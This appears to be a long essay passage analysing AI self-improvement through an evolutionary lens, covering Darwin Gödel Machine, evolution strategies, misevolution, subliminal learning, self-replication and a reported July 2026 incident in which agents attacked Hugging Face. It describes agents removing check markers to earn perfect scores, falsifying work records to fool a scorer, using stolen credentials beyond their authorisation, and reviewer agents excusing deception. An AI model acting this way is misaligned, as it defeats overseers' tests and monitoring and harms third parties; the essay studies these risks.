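| The first agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
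| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot scores come from a sample of tasks, and the improvement on the whole benchmark was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Removing the archive hurt performance the most, because one bad modification then held back everything that followed. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a program that always copied the highest-scoring agent could have missed them.

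One agent replaced a tool that overwrote whole files with a tool that could change a single passage. Others made several attempts at a task and asked a language model to choose the best. Some of these features also worked well with other models. When the researchers put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with the same model. But when they changed the model in the best Polyglot agent, its advantage over the first agent shrank to little more than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but the SWE-bench result supports this much better than the Polyglot result does.

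They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. That fits the earlier example of the four agents and a saboteur, because each child agent ran in a sealed environment and could not affect another's score.

### An agent that defeated its check

A separate run did produce reward hacking. When its prompt grew very long, the language model in the agents tended to write out a tool command and a plausible result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues used the run to test whether evolution could fix this fault.

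The check relied on markers that the agent's code added to its records whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. An agent earned up to 1 point for avoiding this, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over three programming tasks.

After 150 rounds, one agent had reached a score of 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use, and later versions tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the text. Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers against its instructions, so the check could not detect the results the model was still inventing.

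The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification. Some agents still cheated, but the researchers report that cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the code. The Avida programs needed many generations of random mutation to evolve a way around Ofria's test, whereas a language model can edit the relevant lines directly.

### Breeding with editable parts

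Zhang and colleagues describe their method as "open-ended", meaning that it keeps unusual and low-scoring agents in case they lead to better ones, which is different from open selection. Boudry calls the system breeding because people chose the tests. The rest of the design supports him, since people also wrote the formula for choosing parents and the rule for admission to the archive, and the agents could not change either.

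One rule does resemble selection in nature. As in Tierra, only those able to reproduce have descendants, and here an agent must be able to edit code to produce a child. Only about half the children in the SWE-bench run could do this. But editing code is also the skill the researchers wanted, and they designed the test that determines which agents have it.

The researchers had less control over variation because the agents chose which features to add. In the run on invented tool use, they also lost some control over measurement, because the score they defined depended on records that each agent's own code produced.

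Later work has changed other parts of the loop. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. This measure is closer to biological fitness than a single agent's test score, although people still chose this criterion. Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

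Zhang and colleagues suggest also letting agents edit the formula for choosing parents, because a better search might speed up improvement. But that could let selfish traits spread. An agent that changed the formula to favour its own descendants would gain copies without getting better at coding, and those copies would inherit the change. The benchmark would then no longer determine which agents reproduce, and breeding would have begun to turn into open selection, even inside a sealed environment.

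### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps the programs it evolves separate from the language model that modifies them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it searches for mathematical constructions. The system maintains a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. The language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions.

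The search evolves programs while leaving the language model unchanged. A program that scores well in AlphaEvolve might describe an arrangement of points or speed up a calculation, but it does not help write its successors. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the winner of one round may write the code for the next, so a change in its behavior can affect all its descendants.

This separation limits what an evolved program can do to the process, but a poor evaluator can still reward a useless program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to computation on encrypted data, reports that only correct programs with top scores return to the database. This is a precaution against poor evaluation, because a program can't make up for a wrong answer by being fast. But the test of correctness can itself be incomplete, which is how the sorting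 program that always returned an empty list, in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, got through.

Writing a good evaluator takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only after they had seen early results. Learning this way is safe in mathematics, where an invalid construction harms nobody, but it is riskier with an agent whose mistakes have consequences outside the test.

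### Evolution strategies for language models

The methods so far leave the language model's weights alone. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, evolved the weights themselves, in models with up to 8 billion of them. Their procedure needs no calculation of slopes:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add small random numbers to all the weights of each copy.
2. Give every copy the same kind of task and score its answers.
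3. Convert the scores to *Z*, the number of standard deviations by which each copy beat or missed the average.
4. Move the original model's weights towards the changes in copies that did well and away from those in copies that did badly.
5. Discard the copies and start again from the updated model.

In symbols, if *θ* is the list of weights, the update is

*θ*′ = *θ* + (*α*/*N*) Σ *Zₙεₙ*

where *N* is the number of copies, *εₙ* is the list of random numbers for copy *n*, and *α* sets the size of the step. Take a single weight and two copies. If raising the weight by one unit of noise scores 0.8 and lowering it by one unit scores 0.6, the values of *Z* are 1 and −1. The sum is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, and dividing by the two copies gives 1, so the weight goes up by *α*.

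Variation and selection are both present, but heredity is unusual. Every generation descends from one model that blends the whole previous generation, so no copy has its own line of descendants. The copies also cannot affect one another's scores.

Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a language model on a reward. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model and adjusts the weights to make the better-rewarded answers more likely. On a number puzzle called Countdown, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, while the best form of reinforcement learning they tested raised it by 21.4.

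The test that bears on risk used an obviously flawed reward. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights to give short answers, and rewarded it only for how close each answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If the correct answer was "Red", three meaningless symbols would have earned the full reward.

Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes used this trick, giving answers made of nonsense symbols, when the penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour was small or absent. Larger penalties prevented it. Models trained with evolution strategies had no such penalty and never produced the nonsense, though they earned similar rewards. One version of evolution strategies also kept the model much closer to the original than any reinforcement learning run did.

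Qiu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what the two methods optimise. Evolution strategies score randomly altered copies of a model, so they favour a region of similar models that score well on average. Suppose an honest model scores 0.8 and its altered copies also average 0.8, while a cheating model scores 1.0 but its altered copies average 0.3. Evolution strategies will favour the honest model. Reinforcement learning instead adds randomness to each word of an answer, which creates many chances to produce a single rewarded symbol by accident.

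By this explanation, evolution strategies would favour the cheat if its altered copies averaged 0.95. Some tricks do keep working after small changes. Karl Sims evolved tall virtual creatures that got their speed by falling over, and a slightly taller or thinner one would fall over too. The method may therefore protect against fragile exploits but do little about robust ones.

The evidence is also limited to one model and one reward, with four runs for each setting, and Qiu and colleagues say that they still need direct evidence for their explanation. The results are enough to refute the idea that evolutionary methods must exploit a flawed score more than other training does, but they can't show that evolutionary methods are safer in general. An agent that can edit its own records has far more ways to cheat than a model rewarded for brevity.

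### When agents change as they work

Many commercial and research agents now change themselves during use by saving memories or writing tools for later tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured whether this makes agents less safe. They use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that come from an agent's own attempts to improve, without an attacker steering it. They studied four things an agent can change: the model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the order in which it carries out the steps of a task).

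To test memory, the researchers had a coding agent built on a large model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a set of software tasks three times and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it for harmful code. To test workflow, they used a search program that tried 20 rounds of changes to an agent's procedure and kept the version that did best on ordinary coding problems. The last column gives the results after the researchers added a short instruction telling the first agent to treat its memories only as references and the second to pay attention to safety.

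| Measure | Before | After | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The winning workflow, which looked harmless, asked the model for three solutions and picked the best. When the request was harmful, the most complete solution was often the most dangerous. In one case, the workflow chose working code for contacting an attacker's server over a version that only printed a message.

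Memory also led agents to copy whatever had earned good ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases in which an agent with records of past successes received a new request. Leading models often chose the action that had worked before, even when it hurt the customer or the company. One medical agent suggested deep breathing to a person who had been shot. Without the memories, none of the models behaved unsafely in these cases. In a longer simulation, a customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then gave one unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and began giving refunds freely.

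Changes to the weights had slower effects. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. The model's safety scores fell gradually over 200 steps of training, even though the problems contained nothing overtly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score. A different agent, trained to operate a computer, lost its caution about fraudulent websites.

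It is harder to tell from the tool results whether the agents became less safe over time. Eight models wrote a tool for a harmless task and then reused it where security mattered, with unsafe outcomes 65.5% of the time on average. The most careful model refused to adopt internet software containing hidden malicious code in only 7.28% of cases. An explicit instruction to judge the software's safety raised that rate to 69.0%. The agents may have been this careless from the beginning, and there is no earlier, safer version to compare them with.

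Most of what Shao and colleagues call evolution is also not natural selection. An agent that saves its own memories has no competitors, and Absolute-Zero trains a single model by reinforcement learning. In the Price equation, such changes belong to the second term, not the selection term. The workflow search clearly did use selection, because it scored many variants and kept the best one, but people set the criterion, so it was breeding rather than natural selection. The search kept the unwanted trait because its score measured coding and ignored refusals.

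In the experiments, agents became more willing to do harm when asked, or relied too heavily on a behavior that had earned praise. These faults are serious in a system that handles money or medical questions, but they are very different from the traits Hendrycks predicts. None of the experiments found agents harming rivals or trying to multiply.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Heredity can be a problem even without selection. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a preference to another through data with no visible connection to that preference, provided both started from the same base model. They called this subliminal learning.

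Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. The design is simple.

1. Instructions tell a "teacher" model that it loves, say, wolves.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers throw out any answer that contains anything else and keep 10,000 examples.
3. A "student", which begins as a copy of the same model but never sees the instructions about wolves, trains on the numbers.
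4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Some students started naming the teacher's animal. The data never mentioned wolves, so filtering for them would have removed nothing. The trait seems to pass through small differences between the numbers the teacher writes and those the ordinary model would have written. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which another group made the student ignore the places where the two models' predictions differed, and the effect disappeared.

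Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. They used LoRA, a common method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additions to them. The addition to each weight matrix is a scaled product of two narrow matrices, and the rank is the narrow dimension they share. A higher rank gives the student more numbers to adjust. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while very low and very high ranks transmitted little. When the researchers trained all the model's weights, the effect disappeared.

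It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The next table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named a wolf at rank 32. The original model named one 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
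| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The student's preference depended largely on the name "Qwen" in the prompt. When Nief and colleagues switched on the learned additions only at that word, most of the effect returned. When they switched the additions off only at that word, the effect nearly disappeared.

They call subliminal learning a fragile artefact, and their results justify caution about its importance. Preferences for dolphins never passed on, and Llama 3.1, a model from another family, showed no effect for any animal they tried. But a fragile effect can still be hard to detect. A breeder who tested the second student under the name Qwen would have seen almost no preference for wolves, even though the same student mentioned them nearly every time under the name ChatGPT.

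Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which is another reason not to dismiss it. They trained those models through a paid OpenAI service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's methods, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the explanation from LoRA applies. The traits that Nief and colleagues tested were mostly favourite animals, so their results don't show whether a more complicated tendency, such as deceiving testers, would pass through as easily.

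Because of subliminal learning, an AI model's ancestry matters in a way that the content of its training data doesn't reveal. This doesn't apply to every evolutionary method. The language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine never trains on its predecessors' output, so unwanted behavior can be passed on only through code, which people can read.

### How a local fault becomes an inherited one

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give a general account of when a mistake persists beyond the task in which it happened. They imagine two coding agents that both bypass a permission check to finish a task. The first does it once and keeps no record. The second saves the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task, and uses the skill again elsewhere. Developers then train a new model on examples of the second agent's work, and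 the new model learns the workaround without having encountered the original permission check.

Both agents made the same initial mistake, but the second agent's version spread because it was retained and scored well. In Gong and colleagues' scheme, an updater proposes changes to the system in each round, an evaluator guides the choice among them, and the chosen change becomes part of the next version. A fault that enters at any of these points can persist. Faults that alter the updater or evaluator are the most troublesome because they influence every later choice.

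They list six ways in which such risks appear. The experiments already described supply at least a partial example of each.

| Form of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Priorities drift away from the intended goal | A service agent gives refunds to earn high ratings |
| Errors build on earlier errors | Absolute-Zero's safety scores fall as training continues |
| Stored experience becomes misleading | A medical agent applies past successes to an emergency |
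| A safeguard weakens as performance improves | The best coding workflow refuses fewer harmful requests |
| The evaluation rewards the wrong changes | An agent removes the markers that its check relies on |
| Descendants inherit a fault | A student acquires its teacher's preference from numbers |

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Their story of the two agents is hypothetical, and nobody in these experiments traced a single fault from one agent's memory into another model's weights. There is some evidence for the individual steps, but not yet for the full sequence.

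Their most useful advice is about how to prove that a fault was inherited. Several descendants of a model may share a fault because they inherited it or because they were all trained on the same bad data. Telling these apart requires a record of which version came from which, and separate tests of each descendant. The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine provides such a record, which Zhang and colleagues used to find the exact modification that removed the markers. An agent that keeps rewriting one memory file leaves much less evidence. Deleting the original source of a fault may not help if later versions have already absorbed its effects.

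Gong and colleagues also propose putting safety checks into the selection step, so that an unsafe update is rejected however well it scores on other measures. AlphaEvolve applies the same rule to incorrect programs. The approach should work for faults that a check can recognise, such as a skill that bypasses permissions, but a preference that appears only under one system prompt would pass the checks.

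### Control and creativity

Researchers who work on evolutionary methods have worried about this for some time. In 2020 Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman wrote about a tension between control and creativity in open-ended AI. A search with enough freedom to find things its designers would never have thought of may also find things they would have forbidden.

Experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped to develop, give a rough measure of how much one kind of control reduces performance. The system scored 39.7% on SWE-bench when only the best agent could reproduce, and 50.0% when weaker agents could too. Both versions used the same tests and the same sealed environment. Developers can therefore allow more variety while still deciding what counts as success, so control and performance conflict less here than they would if agents could choose their own tests.

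Clune and Lehman had also argued, with other colleagues, that optimising a numerical measure often leads to undesirable results. Zhang and colleagues see the agent that removed its markers as an example. The experiment on short answers complicates the argument, because two methods optimised the same flawed measure and only one produced nonsense, so the choice of search method can matter as well as the choice of measure. In 2018 Lehman and his colleagues showed that evolution strategies produce networks that tolerate random changes to their weights, because the method improves a population's average reward. This finding supports the explanation Qiu and colleagues give, although the network in the earlier study had about 167,000 weights instead of billions.

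Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improvement could amplify misalignment over many generations if benchmarks leave out safety. The workflow experiment supports this warning on a small scale, since 20 rounds of selection for coding ability removed most of an agent's refusals. Zhang and colleagues also hope that people could direct the same process towards safety. The agent that scored 1.67 is some evidence that this could work, because it reduced the invented tool results without cheating.

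One safeguard they suggest is a part of the system that agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. This part would have to cover more than the evaluator, because the agent with the perfect score changed only the records that the checking code read, not the code itself.

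## What is observed in the development and release of AI models

In nearly all of these experiments, one group of researchers chose the tests and controlled the copying. Nobody does both for the AI industry as a whole, so the only way to find out whether released models evolve, and in which direction, is to observe them. Lewontin's conditions are easiest to check when developers publish a model's weights, because other people then build on the model in public.

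### Family trees of published models

Much of this building happens on Hugging Face, the site that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. People who upload a fine-tuned model there can record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to reconstruct family trees among all 1.86 million models then public on the site.

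One family tree consists of a language model made by IBM and its 146 descendants. The original has 18 children. Five are fine-tuned versions, and the rest are compressed copies that need less memory. Only two of the 18 have children of their own. In other families, some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

Each model has a public record of its licence, task, languages and other details. Laufer and colleagues treated this record as the model's DNA and measured how many terms two records shared, counting rare terms more heavily. They got broadly similar results when they used other measures and when they compared the models' documentation. They did not compare the models' weights or test how the models behave.

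Models from the same family were much more alike than models drawn at random, as heredity requires. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which random mutation would not produce. If a parent's record has ten entries and each child changes two at random, each child differs from the parent in two entries, and the children usually differ from each other in three or four. If both children instead make the same two changes, they match each other exactly but still differ from the parent. Fine-tuning is closer to the second case, because developers tend to want the same changes.

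| Trait | Difference between parent and child | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Changes in 15% of cases | From restrictive or commercial terms towards open ones |
| Task | Changes in 23% of cases | From basic processing of text or speech towards more specialised tasks |
| Languages | The child usually lists fewer | Towards English alone |
| Documentation | The child's is about half as long | Towards automatically generated text |

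The change in licences is the most relevant to safety. Google's Gemma licence forbids some uses of the model and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to pass on the terms as well. When a descendant of a Gemma model has a different licence, the new licence most often lacks these provisions, which may breach the original agreement. So a restriction that the first developer attached to a model can disappear within a generation. The study can't show whether a model's habit of refusing harmful requests disappears as easily, since that habit is stored in the model's weights and a licence is only a line of text that the uploader types in.

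Laufer and colleagues suggest that these drifts reflect pressure from the market or from developers' habits. But they measured how models differ from their parents, which is transmission in the terms of the Price equation. Selection would mean that models with open licences have more children than models with restrictive ones, and the researchers don't report whether this happens.

Models differ in how many descendants they leave, as IBM's 18 show. But a model from a famous company may attract developers because of the company's name, which is closer to luck than to fitness in Godfrey-Smith's framework. Long lines of descent also matter less to the public than their length suggests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 7% of downloads from the site go to models that people derived from other models in two or more rounds.

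The trees are also incomplete, because they include only the relationships that uploaders declared. Changes to the site's forms can look like changes in the models. Published models meet Lewontin's first two conditions, but the evidence for the third is weak.

### What developers reject and what audiences reward

Boudry's case for domestication depends on developers refusing to pass on disobedience, and OpenAI did refuse in at least one recent case. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the company called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

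This is selection against a disobedient model, and OpenAI gave up a product in a highly competitive market to do it, which counts against the strong claim that competition always outweighs caution. But OpenAI reportedly kept the model's base, the network before the later training that shapes much of a model's behaviour, for further training. The next model may be free of the fault if it came from the later training, but the fault could return if it came from the base. The selection is therefore weak, like that of a dog breeder who refuses to sell a vicious puppy but breeds from its mother again.

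Developers also can't reject faults that their tests miss, and customers may reward traits that the developers never meant to encourage. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a language model learns from an audience's preferences. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks: selling a product, campaigning for a candidate and posting about a news story.

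1. The model receives a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and writes two messages about it.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personal histories, say what they think of the messages and choose one.
3. The researchers train the model on the message that the majority preferred and discard the other. In a second version of the method, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.
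4. The trained model competes with the original over 1,024 products, candidates or articles that it has not seen before.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The models had instructions to be truthful throughout. The results are for the version that also used comments. "False" means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two.

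| Task | Model | Share of choices won against the original | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both training methods, harmful content increased after training in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training even though audiences liked them better.

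The study's best-known figures need careful reading. Disinformation rose 188.6% from a low base, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in their detailed results the two numbers come from different training methods. The summary's election figures come from different models. Under the simpler method, Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often while gaining almost no sales, so dishonesty wasn't always what won customers.

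The gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56% of the time. Neither the people nor the simulated customers could receive the product, find that the description was false and shop elsewhere next time. Boudry and Friederich's airline example relies on that kind of feedback, since passengers and regulators learn about crashes.

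El and Zou tested competition for an audience rather than competition to reproduce. Both messages came from the same model, and El and Zou did not copy or delete any models. The results support part of Hendrycks's claim about market selection, because they show that rewarding commercial success can reduce honesty even when nobody wants it to. Selection among models would also require companies to adopt more deceptive models in place of honest ones, and nobody has measured whether they do.

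### Copying without human control

All the copying so far depends on people, who upload, download or release the models. Under open selection, AI systems would have to copy themselves. In their July reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cited tests from two studies, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) and *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026). Systems copied themselves without explicit instructions in the first study and made unauthorised copies in the second.

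Copying alone is not evolution, which also requires the copies to differ. If an agent copies itself exactly onto 100 computers and the owners delete half of the copies, the remaining copies are identical to the deleted ones.

Suppose that ten of the 100 copies have written themselves notes on how to avoid deletion and pass them to their own copies. A purge removes 80% of the ordinary copies but only 20% of those with notes, leaving 18 ordinary copies and eight with notes. The share with notes has risen from 10% to 31%. If the survivors multiply equally and the owners repeat the purge, it rises to 64%. This population meets all of Lewontin's conditions and is evolving resistance to control, although the underlying model has not changed.

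Müller and colleagues cite no case of this kind. Such a case could plausibly arise among agents that keep memories, because memories vary and are easy to copy. It is less likely among agents that copy only their weights, since Hintze's self-copying language models stopped evolving once they copied themselves perfectly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 is the most serious known case of AI agents acting together against their developer's wishes, so it is a good test of whether evolution is needed to explain such behaviour. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a colleague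 from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had trained the research model by reinforcement learning, partly to make it persistent and good at working with other agents. In its technical report, OpenAI says that this training sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that cheating and attempts to reach systems outside the task had become more common during training. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become more common overall, but the more serious ones,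 such as those that shared data, increased sharply.

In OpenAI's explanation, reinforcement learning adjusted one network at a time according to how well its attempts scored. No agents copied themselves, and no variants competed for survival. The process could still be called selection, because successful attempts shape the network and failed ones don't. But people set the tasks and the rewards, so even on that description it would be breeding with a flawed score, which results in reward hacking.

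This explanation fits the agents' aims better than a drive to survive or multiply does. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete by permitted means. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

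The agents had already worked out what answers to submit, but they held off because they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They therefore looked for ways to falsify the record. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents' written reasoning about falsification concerned the scorer, not human reviewers.

Selfishness is an especially poor description of how the agents treated one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others, and a few crashed their own runs in the process. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

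About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, which recalls Hendrycks's prediction that AIs might favour their own kind. Hamilton's rule would favour sacrifice among such close relatives only if the help led to more copies of the helpers' traits, and neither report describes this. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and they seem to have extended the habit to strangers. As Hendrycks feared, the agents cooperated at the expense of outsiders, in this case Hugging Face, but they did so without the evolutionary history he thought would lead to such behaviour.

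METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of the rewards comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI also searched its records with hindsight, and a behaviour that became more common during training may not have caused the attack.

### Habits that spread among the agents

Something closer to evolution happened on the message board, where habits spread from one agent to another. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and a few others began to use its mailbox. The next day an agent examined a third mailbox and deliberately copied the arrangement, and its own mailbox eventually received 124 entries. A technique for falsifying records spread the same way, and about 7% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied used it.

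These habits varied, passed from agent to agent and differed in how often others adopted them. No designer had set a criterion for selecting them, so this was open selection, even though the agents themselves did not reproduce. It was also much faster than genetic evolution because the agents invented and copied habits on purpose. The habits that spread were mostly useful for coordination, and a habit could succeed without harming the agents that adopted it.

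Habits of this kind normally disappear when the agents shut down, but training is one of two ways they can last. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and within two days new agents had built another. The research model had been trained while an earlier board was available, and OpenAI thinks that reinforcement of such behaviour probably made the model more likely to repeat it. If so, the model had inherited a tendency that remained after all the messages were deleted.

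Inheritance can also happen through the surroundings. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that the earlier agents had left in a shared system, and used it to regain administrator access. They did not need to share ancestry with the earlier agents to benefit from their work. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and the models derived from it, which was selection against a whole lineage. That could prevent inheritance through weights, but removing what the agents had left behind required a separate clean-up.

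### AI systems as breeders

The domestication argument depends on people doing the breeding. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures that bear on how long this will remain true. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. It cautioned that people still supervise the work Claude leads, and that it used its own models to rate who had led what.

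The published percentage also combines different parts of research, including designing new variants, writing the tests and deciding which variants to keep. If Claude mostly proposes and carries out changes, as the agents did in the Darwin Gödel Machine, Anthropic's staff are still the breeders. They would be giving up that role if Claude also chose the tests and which variants to keep, but the percentage does not show how far this has happened.

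AI systems already do some of the judging. OpenAI is expanding its use of reward models, networks that score another network's behaviour during training, to discourage unsafe actions. It also uses AI to monitor its agents' reasoning and alert staff to signs of deception or sabotage. People choose what these systems should look for, but nobody could read everything the agents write. The judging systems therefore determine part of the criterion, and any mistakes they make become part of it too.

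METR's investigation shows how such mistakes can happen. Its three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the second of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had lied.

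The investigators noticed that the reviewing agent often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another reviewing agent to look again, it suggested that the first review might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

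METR didn't compare GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer from another company, so the model may have been gullible in general rather than lenient towards models like itself. Either fault would matter if a developer used such a reviewer to decide which models to keep, because the behaviour it excused could pass to later models.
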